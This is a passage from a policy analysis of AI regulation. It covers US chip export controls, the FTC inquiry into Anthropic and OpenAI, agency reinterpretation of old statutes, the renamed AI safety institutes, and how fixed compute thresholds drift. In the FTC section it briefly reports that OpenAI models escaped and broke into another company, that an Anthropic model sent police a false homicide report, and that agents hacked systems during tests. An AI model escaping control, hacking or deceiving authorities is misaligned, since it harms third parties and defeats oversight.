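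The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had been expecting one for some time. Still, the scandal made Nvidia's position harder to defend. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government. The New York Times had reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

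Mahoney and Thelen's version of the theory fits the years of hesitation better than it fits the events of November. By then, other parts of the executive branch had taken over the drafting, so Nvidia's access to the Commerce Department was of little use.

Congress may now act as well. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence authorisation bill. His was the last approval the bills needed to enter the package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier draft made the ban permanent. The act's provisions on remote access could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority after the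 fact.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the equipment that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to Chinese chipmakers. Its sponsors have softened it so that companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, and the White House often seeks changes at this stage. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on chips that companies wanted to sell to China. Its sponsor says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. The new measure looks more likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century and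 Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China.

### Limits on who, not on how far

These export controls count as conditional permission on the scale from disclosure to a cap, and most depend on who the buyer or user is, though Congress may soon forbid some sales outright.

| Measure | What it restricts | What triggers it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | Sales of advanced chips | Buyer's country or headquarters | In force, with later changes |
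| Diffusion Rule on chips | Sales almost everywhere | Destination and its allocation | Never enforced; deleted |
| Diffusion Rule on weights | Export of closed models' weights | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Never enforced; deleted |
| January 2026 rule | Sales of H200-class chips to China | Buyer's country | In force; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Remote access rule | Supply of over 12 million TPP | User's headquarters | In force |
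| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of Blackwell-class chips; remote access | Buyer's or user's country | In the defence bill, awaiting final text |

Only the control on weights depended on how much computing power a developer had used for training, and nobody ever enforced it.

BIS justifies the remote access rule by what advanced models could do, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. Those dangers don't depend on where a company has its headquarters. Yet an American developer can buy a million chips and train the largest model in history in Texas without applying to BIS for a licence, unless it exports something BIS controls.

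The controls may even help American developers advance further. When manufacturers cannot meet demand, a chip that BIS keeps out of China is likely to go to another buyer, often an American one, so the number of chips in the world stays about the same. The rule's supporters openly want an advantage. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) quotes its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the rule will help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

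These controls got further than other limits because Republicans who would oppose a cap on American companies will vote to restrict Chinese ones. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. It would be hard to win a majority that large for a measure that also applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What a general limit would need

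Export controls would need a different trigger to become a general limit. BIS could require a licence for any data centre abroad that supports a training run above a certain size, whoever the customer is. It could base the wording on the deleted control on weights. But such a rule would also cover data centres in Europe and Japan, and the Diffusion Rule met fierce resistance partly because it covered countries that the US does not regard as adversaries.

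BIS could make a smaller change through licence conditions. It has not said how it will judge applications for remote access, so a future administration could demand safety tests, a cap on the size of training runs or a right to inspect the data centre. American companies that build in the five newly controlled countries would also face these conditions if BIS ended their exemption. BIS would not need a new statute to impose the conditions, at least on its current reading of its powers, but a later administration could drop them just as easily.

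Domestic training is the largest gap. The 2018 Act governs exports, reexports and transfers abroad, and a training run in Texas is none of these, even on a generous reading. BIS does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which could affect some laboratories' staff but would fall far short of limiting training. A general limit would require a new statute or, for some purposes, presidential action under another existing law. Export controls that covered only training abroad would give developers a reason to move it to the United States.

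The tools for enforcement are further along. A rule that limited everyone would require officials to know where large numbers of chips are and who uses them. Suppliers and data centres are now gathering this information because of export controls on China, through ownership checks, monthly reports and perhaps location tracking. Nvidia and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports, but Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for government audits. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

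### Whether the controls make agreed limits harder

Critics of export controls argue that they deepen the rivalry that drives the race. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants to hold their country back permanently, they have reason to build their own chips, hide their progress and treat proposals for a joint limit as another way to keep them behind. An agreement would require each side to believe that the other would accept equal terms, but American officials have described the controls as a way to stay ahead.

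China's conduct gives this argument some support. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington widened its chip controls. A few months earlier it had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it has been willing to break off safety talks because of another dispute. The remote access rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, which made it harder to see as an ordinary technical measure.

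The controls could also strain relations with countries that would have to join any wider agreement. BIS threatens import restrictions or a worse status in its export system for states that tolerate evasion. When the Diffusion Rule came out, FedScoop reported a warning from Jason Oxman, the head of a technology trade group, that it was written with little regard for global alliances. His members had money at stake, but several European governments were also unhappy with the rule.

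Supporters of the controls can answer that China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan named semiconductors as a priority. They can add that a country with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind, and that the controls give the United States something to trade. In principle, it could offer China more chips in return for limits on training that both sides could verify.

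So far the US government has not traded export controls for limits on Chinese AI development. When the Trump administration relaxed the controls in December 2025, it asked for a 25% fee but did not require any limit on how far Chinese developers could take their models. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make a trade harder, because a statutory ban would leave the president with less to offer. Whether the controls help or hurt an agreement therefore depends a good deal on whether a future government is willing and able to give them up.

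Even verification tools can become a source of dispute between the United States and China. A limit that both countries trusted would probably need some way to count and locate chips. But in July 2025, after American lawmakers called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold in China contained back doors.

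## Reinterpreting safety and consumer-protection mandates

BIS stretched its power over exports to cover rented computing, and officials at other American agencies might reinterpret older and broader mandates in a similar way. Those that concern safety or consumer protection apply to American developers at home, where export controls mostly do not. Courts have upheld some such reinterpretations and struck down others, including one of the best prepared.

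### How to convert a mandate

Conversion of this sort needs a statute with broad words, such as "unfair" or "any air pollutant", that can cover a danger nobody had in mind when Congress chose them. It also needs someone willing to adopt the new reading, usually the head of an agency. The agency then has to build a record of documents, data and testimony that show why the old words fit the new danger. If companies sue, the agency also has to persuade a court to accept the reading.

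An agency normally gathers evidence before it announces a new interpretation of its mandate. Companies find it hard to challenge an agency that is only asking questions, and their answers may supply evidence the agency will later need in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has reached the evidence-gathering stage with AI.

### The FTC's inquiry

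The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the tests that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes, a company deceives consumers if it misleads reasonable people in a way likely to affect what they buy or do. It acts unfairly if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that the injury only has to be likely, so the FTC could in principle act before an accident.

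The FTC has converted its power over unfair practices before. Congress never passed a general law on how companies must protect personal data, so in the 2000s the FTC began to argue that careless security was itself an unfair practice. Most cases ended in settlements in which companies agreed to adopt particular security practices and submit to outside audits. In several cases they also had to delete models trained on illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the FTC could treat AI safety the same way and build, case by case, something resembling a licensing regime.

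The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems willing, up to a point, to apply existing law to AI agents. In September 2026 he said the United States should use its existing legal tools when agents cause harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers. He refuses to describe agents as breaking loose with wills of their own, because in his view they carried out instructions, and whoever gave the instructions is responsible. If a court agreed, a developer could not defend itself by blaming the model.

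Five days later the FTC confirmed an inquiry it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that in October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The requested documents concern safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. By early November the FTC had accused neither company of breaking the law. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that the inquiry might lead to changes in its models' design, though companies tend to list every plausible risk in such filings.

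To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. OpenAI's escaped models broke into another company, and one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, but it is hard to name a consumer who suffered such an injury from either. A deception case looks easier, because a developer that breaks the safety framework California requires it to publish may have misled its customers. A state reporting duty could therefore give the FTC evidence, even though the FTC had no part in writing it. The FTC would still have to show that the framework's promises mattered to customers, and few people read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot.

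If the FTC won or settled a case against an AI developer, the order could forbid the company to release a model until an outside assessor had approved its safeguards. Release would then require permission, but only for that company. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and a company that breaks one faces civil penalties, which the agency generally cannot seek for a first offence. But an order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the FTC had demanded reasonable security without saying what that meant. An order that only told a developer to make its models safe would probably fail for the same reason.

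An industry-wide rule would be even harder. In 2025 another appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on cancelling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

Ferguson's record also gives reason for doubt. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, about a year after making it final. A case about a developer's own agents is different, but the FTC might still not act against developers over misuse by customers while Ferguson is chairman. The FTC has also proposed to use its power over deception against some state AI laws.

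State officials can use similar laws of their own. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for violating consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Criminal law looks less promising. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the main computer-crime statute requires intent, and a developer whose agent hacked somebody during a test can say it didn't intend to. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer in existing law. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks consumer-protection liability may extend further than the hacking laws.

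### What other old statutes allow

The Institute for Law & AI surveyed American law in 2024 to see whether existing powers could support a full system for licensing AI chips, training and release. It concluded that they could not, but it found several partial substitutes.

The government could write safety conditions into its contracts, for example by barring suppliers from releasing an advanced model that nobody had reviewed. Courts require only a reasonably close link between such conditions and economical procurement. A developer could avoid the conditions by giving up federal business. An administration can also use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test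 AI models*.

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting order, also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory a president could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, but none has used this power since the Cold War. Another part of the act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such agreements could cover a pause or an agreed pace for scaling up training runs. AI companies have been asking Washington for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits, though Ferguson doubts that they are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

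In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that no existing statute lets the president force developers to submit models for vetting. They read the Defense Production Act's information powers as meant for finding weak points in supply chains. The Institute for Law & AI was more favourable to Biden's use of those powers in his executive order to require reporting, and called the public arguments against it "legally dubious". It accepted, however, that indefinite reporting was unusual, because earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one moment. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The two positions are compatible, because a power to ask for test results need not include a power to demand the model.

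Free speech law may be a further obstacle, even where Congress has given an agency clear authority. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It still treats limits on releasing a model as prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which courts examine with particular suspicion.

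An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that regulators take the bolder step of designating Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important under a law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve would then supervise their cloud businesses. A judge would surely ask whether Congress meant a banking law to be used this way, and American courts have become much less willing to accept such readings.

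### Tobacco, greenhouse gases and the courts

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The statute defined drugs broadly, including products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Under a determined commissioner, the agency had spent two years gathering strong evidence, including the companies' own documents, that manufacturers designed cigarettes to sustain addiction. It chose a modest rule that restricted sales and advertising to minors.

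The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's reading of the drug statute in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority noted that the FDA had said for decades that it lacked authority over tobacco, and that Congress had meanwhile passed six tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority also thought that the statute, if it applied, would oblige the FDA to ban cigarettes because the agency could not call them safe. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco but did not let it ban cigarettes outright. Congress also told the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rule, so the earlier attempt had some lasting value.

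The tobacco case should worry people who want to combine layering with conversion. If Congress passed a disclosure law for AI, a company could argue that legislators had considered frontier models and chosen disclosure, so no older statute could give an agency the power to stop those models. Passing a weak law might therefore prevent regulators from finding stronger powers in an older one. A clause saying that the new law leaves other agencies' powers unchanged would reduce this risk.

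In 2003, by contrast, the EPA said it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the climate, and Massachusetts and others sued. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2007, again by five to four. The Clean Air Act covers "any air pollutant" that endangers public health or welfare, and it mentions effects on weather and climate, as Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA’s Ability to Fight Climate Change* notes. The court told the EPA to decide from the science whether the gases were dangerous. In 2009 the EPA found that six of them were, and this "endangerment finding" became the basis for vehicle emission standards.

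Outsiders could force the EPA to act because the Clean Air Act requires it to regulate a pollutant once it finds a danger. The FTC has no comparable duty to bring a case, so people who want it to act on AI depend much more on who runs the agency.

The EPA's most ambitious use of the Clean Air Act, the 2015 Clean Power Plan, would have pushed utilities from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and rejected the EPA's reading of the Act in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. A federal licence for every frontier model would almost certainly count as such a matter, given how much money the AI industry is spending.

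Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the court ended Chevron deference. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have preferred another. Two administrations could therefore interpret the same words in opposite ways and both win in court. Judges must now decide which reading is best. This makes a new interpretation harder to defend in court, but one that succeeds should be harder for the next administration to reverse. Congress can still explicitly give agencies discretion, for instance by letting them set "appropriate" conditions, and anyone drafting an AI statute has good reason to use such words.

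The Trump administration has since used both rulings to give up a power. On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency argues that the Clean Air Act never authorised it to regulate vehicles to address climate change, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. If the courts agree, a later president could not restore the standards without Congress. Grist adds that this could hurt industry, because states and private parties might then be free to set their own rules or sue.

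Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states joined a second case in March. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the litigation for 30 days, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. Menton complained in the mid-August post that the court had still set no timetable for the main arguments.

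| Reading | Adopted | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: cigarettes deliver a drug | 1996 | Supreme Court rejected it in 2000 | Under four years |
| FTC: careless data security is unfair | 2005 | An appeals court accepted it in 2015 | Still in use |
| EPA: greenhouse gases endanger the public | 2009 | EPA repealed the finding in 2026; lawsuits continue | About 16 years |
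| EPA: power plant rules can shift utilities away from coal | 2015 | Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and rejected the reading in 2022 | Never took effect |
| FTC: Rytr's review-writing tool is unfair | 2024 | FTC set the order aside in 2025 | About a year |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the most durable reading is the one the FTC built up through small settlements. By the time a company challenged it in an appeals court, dozens of others had already complied. The EPA and the FDA each announced a reading that affected a whole industry at once, which gave the industry a reason and an opportunity to sue. For AI, this suggests that a case against one developer for breaking a promise is a better approach than a national licence that officials find in an old statute. Conversion would therefore probably limit developers slowly, one company at a time.

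### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and both have since renamed it and changed its purpose. Neither institute has its own statute, so each government could convert its institute without persuading a legislature or a judge.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new mandate concentrates on national security and crime, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and leaves out bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept its research staff and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It still tests frontier models. Ball and Frazier report that it found Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft agreed to testing in May 2026,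 according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But the institute has never had legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", and he made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government. Its work has changed less than its official description. It still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It also has access to more companies' models, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing agreements with it. According to CAISI, developers often supply models with reduced safeguards. The agreements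 also allow testing in classified settings.

Political control was more visible in the choice of director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. His successor is Chris Fall, and the centre still lacks permanent legal standing.

The Trump administration then began pushing its own creation back toward oversight. After Mythos alarmed officials, the White House drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing in May with about three hours' notice. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning, worried that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice. Advocates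 of gradual change hope for much the same process.

The version Trump signed in June shortens the window to 30 days and states that nothing in it creates a mandatory licence. Just Security lists this disclaimer as an addition to the earlier draft, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it from a leaked copy of that draft, so the shorter window was probably the main concession. Officials finalised the testing framework in August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Commerce Department had already intervened without the framework in June, when BIS used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to the Brennan Center.

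Supporters of voluntary testing disagree with Sacks about where it leads. Ball and Frazier recommend it partly because they think it is the arrangement most likely to prevent mandatory testing. It has not yet led to mandatory testing or prevented it. The centre already has the skills and relationships that a licensing office would need, which makes a licence easier to introduce after an accident. Until a licence is required, a developer that dislikes the terms of testing can withdraw.

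### Zoning and electricity

Laws written for other purposes have also given local residents and grid regulators ways to limit AI. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a data-centre complex planned for about 2,100 acres, because the county had not properly advertised its public hearings. The ruling held up an enormous amount of computing power by enforcing a rule that protects neighbours' right to be heard.

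Federal energy regulators did something similar in November 2024, when they rejected a plan to send more electricity directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to an Amazon data centre. They said the grid operator had not justified the special terms. The following year the companies signed a larger deal that routed the power through the grid.

These decisions can delay training, but a developer can often build in another county. Like Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium, they also affect data centres that have little to do with frontier AI. They concern local harms such as noise and electricity prices, so a company that addresses those harms can then train whatever it likes.

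### The democratic objection

Many people object to reinterpretation because it lets officials decide what elected legislators should decide. If Congress has considered AI licensing and not passed it, an agency that reads a licensing power into a 1930s statute gives one side what it could not win by a vote. Voters may not notice, and they cannot remove the official directly. The major questions doctrine is partly a legal version of this objection. Reformers cannot easily dismiss the objection, because much of the gradual route's appeal is that it avoids a vote they expect to lose.

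Another worry is that the next government inherits whatever this one builds. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that sets up standard review procedures and a successor that may want to abuse them. Once the procedures deter blatant violations, making them more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger, because insiders learn what will pass. Peterson writes about governments' use of AI in their own administration, but accepts that many kinds of standardised procedures can have this weakness. An official who could hold back a model on vague safety grounds might, under another president, hold back models whose answers the president disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives practical grounds for this concern.

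Defenders of reinterpretation reply that legislatures write broad mandates on purpose. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned unfair methods of competition without listing them. The legislators who settled the text explained that a list would never be complete because businesses would keep inventing new methods. Congress used equally broad language when it added consumer protection in 1938. On this view, an official who applies "unfair" to a reckless AI release is doing the job Congress assigned.

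Congress has also corrected the FTC. In 1978 the agency proposed to restrict television advertising to children as unfair, and two years later Congress took away its power to make such a rule. In 1994 Congress wrote the present test for unfairness into the statute. But a correction requires a new law, and the deadlock that makes conversion attractive also makes such a law hard to pass. Congress's silence after an agency adopts a new reading is therefore weak evidence that it approves.

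Reinterpreting a mandate is easiest to defend when the new use stays close to the old purpose. A case against a developer that misled its customers is ordinary consumer protection, even if the product is new. Using the same mandate to cap training runs would be much harder to defend, because the main danger is to the public at large rather than to the product's buyers.

Openness also matters because people can only contest an interpretation of a mandate if they know about it. The FTC would have to state its theory in a public complaint or settlement before it could impose anything on a developer. The White House's testing framework could influence when the public gets a new model, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

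## Rules that stay fixed while AI changes

Drift can change what a rule does without anyone acting, unlike conversion, in which officials reinterpret a mandate. AI changes much faster than medicine or family life, so an AI law that legislators don't update could lose much of its force within a few years.

### How American health insurance shrank

By the mid-1970s more than 80% of Americans had private health insurance, most of them through an employer. The government subsidised this insurance through the tax code and changed the main rules little over the next quarter-century. Hacker reports that the share of workers with insurance from their own employer still fell from 66% to 54% between 1979 and 1998, and from almost 42% to just over 26% among the lowest-paid fifth. By the early 2000s about 43 million Americans went without insurance for a whole year, and almost nine in ten of them lived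 in a family with at least one worker.

No law took this insurance away. Medical costs rose faster than wages, and employers were free to drop coverage or charge workers more for it. Medicare survived intact, but older Americans came to spend a larger share of their income on medical care than when the programme began.

Hacker argues that opponents of the welfare state kept the government from responding to rising medical costs, though he doesn't blame them for the rise itself. Employers defended the 1974 clause that shielded their health plans from state regulation, and in the early 1990s business groups and conservatives defeated President Clinton's plan to extend coverage. A researcher who counted only new laws would have missed this drift entirely. It is hard to say how much of it was deliberate, because Hacker leaves open whether Clinton's plan would have failed anyway.

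In AI, drift presumably favours whoever gains from inaction, usually the industry. A developer whose new models fall outside an old law doesn't have to persuade legislators of anything, as long as they don't amend the law. Drift may also be harder to notice in AI, because few people would know that a model they use had fallen below a legal threshold, whereas workers who lost their health insurance knew it.

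### The politics that drift creates

Drift can also change who fights over a rule later. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) studied the people who lose from drift. Groups that formed around the old rule have to adapt or fail, and new groups form around the problems it no longer solves. Because the old rule stays in force, both have to work around it, often in state legislatures or the courts, and their workarounds create new problems.

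American labour law shows how a law can fail when it isn't updated. Congress passed the main law on private-sector unions in 1935 and last revised it in 1959. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1940s to 6.4% by 2018. States could do little to respond, because the Supreme Court held that the federal law overrode state rules on anything it even arguably covered. Campaigners turned instead to state laws on wages and working conditions, which gave workers individual rights but little bargaining power. A federal disclosure law for AI could have a similar effect if it overrode state laws and Congress then failed to update it.

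In health care, by contrast, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, after drift had begun to hurt some of the businesses that once gained from it. Insurers were losing income from employers, hospitals had more patients who couldn't pay, and both feared that a more radical reform might pass without them. Galvin and Hacker think this shift in interests did much to break the deadlock, though Democrats also needed control of Congress and the presidency.

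AI developers might likewise come to prefer a new rule to an unpredictable future without one. OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during training could be an early sign. But Congress passed the Affordable Care Act 45 years after Medicare, and the Act left the insurers' core business in place.

### A fixed threshold misses more capable models

A compute threshold drifts because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

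t = log 10 ÷ log g years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, this takes about 1.3 years. After that, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations, the American states' threshold, would need fewer than 10²⁵, the European one, so a developer could reach it without triggering either.

Estimates of the actual rate range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At 60 times, the tenfold fall would take less than seven months. The estimates vary too widely to rely on any one figure, but even the slowest rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

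Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations two years after California's law took effect. The model is exempt because it falls just below the law's threshold. If efficiency has tripled each year, an equally capable model would have taken 8.1 × 10²⁶ operations when the law took effect, about eight times the threshold.

Some methods avoid the threshold faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two of them, distillation and fine-tuning. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer can also let a finished model use more compute on each answer, which may improve the answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes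 a duty on this later use of compute.

Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ within five years. Hundreds of models already exceed 10²³. *The Closing Window* adds that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. No compute threshold would work if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

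### The same threshold covers more models

The compute used in the largest training runs is also growing by a factor of roughly 4 to 5 each year, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, has identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and lists 22 more that it cannot confidently rule out. Its list stops at models from around mid-2025, so the true number is now higher.

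Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train released models, and divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

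| Rule | Count in April 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, all models so far | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, all models so far | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new models that year | Not given | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its more extreme scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80. The two forecasts are close, but they use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database includes only notable models, so both forecasts probably miss some. However, some of the models they count would not be subject to the laws, such as those available only in China.

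A law with a fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, while the models it leaves out become more capable. This drift weakens a law meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, but it makes a law meant for the few most advanced developers too broad, since the law starts to cover companies well behind the leaders.

Broader coverage may not mean closer supervision. Galvin and Hacker cite agencies that do not add inspectors as fast as the activities they regulate grow. If the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 and the European Commission's AI Office hires nobody, its staff will have half as much time for each model.

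### A fixed cap on chips

A cap on chip performance offers a better chance that drift will tighten a limit. BIS reviews Chinese orders case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, and it still presumes that it will refuse more powerful ones. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is over that line. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that chips improve by 1.65 times a year. If the best chip improves at that rate, its TPP will reach about

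36,000 × 1.65³ ≈ 162,000

in three years. A chip at the cap would fall from 58% of the best chip's performance to 13%, without BIS changing a word. BIS's separate threshold of 12 million TPP for rented computing power would likewise correspond to about 74 of the best chips, compared with about 333 today.

The cap gets much tighter relative to what American companies can buy, but a Chinese buyer could make up some of the difference by ordering more chips and paying for more electricity. Better training methods also help. If they triple efficiency every year, then after three years a cluster could do work that once took 27 times as many of the same chips. Drift therefore supports the cap as a way to keep China behind, but weakens it as a way to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

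As the gap widens, sellers also have more reason to oppose the cap, because the chips they cannot sell become more valuable than the ones they can. The H200 decision of December 2025, which followed months of lobbying by Nvidia, fits this pattern.

### When a rule grows stricter by itself

Welfare history suggests that a rule whose reach expands without a vote may eventually be replaced. A small part of the Social Security Act of 1935 paid benefits to single mothers. The basic programme changed little for six decades, but migration, changes in family life and the loss of unskilled jobs brought many more people into it. Galvin and Hacker report that the number of families receiving help more than tripled between 1962 and 1982 and had quintupled by 1995. Democrats in the House blocked major cuts for years. Meanwhile, federal officials let 43 states try alternatives, some of which became models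 for the 1996 law that replaced the programme.

Federal disability insurance also expanded through drift, yet Congress has never fundamentally revised it, so expansion doesn't always provoke repeal. But an AI limit that tightened by itself would affect companies with much more money than the taxpayers who resented welfare. Each newly covered developer would have a reason to join them in opposing it, including smaller companies that had supported the rule while it applied only to their larger rivals.

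### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

Legislators can also change what a law does by delaying it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, lending or policing, and AI built into medical devices or machinery. Before selling such a system, a company must manage its risks, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This is a weak form of conditional permission, because many companies can assess themselves.

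These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and that some member states had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Without the delay, companies would have faced higher costs and legal uncertainty. The Commission also wanted to cut red tape to make European business more competitive.

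Companies cannot easily follow a requirement that nobody has explained, so the problem with the standards was real. But a law that waits for standards gives its opponents a reason to delay them. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start soon after the standards were ready, or on the later dates if they were not ready in time. The final law fixed the dates, which removed that incentive.

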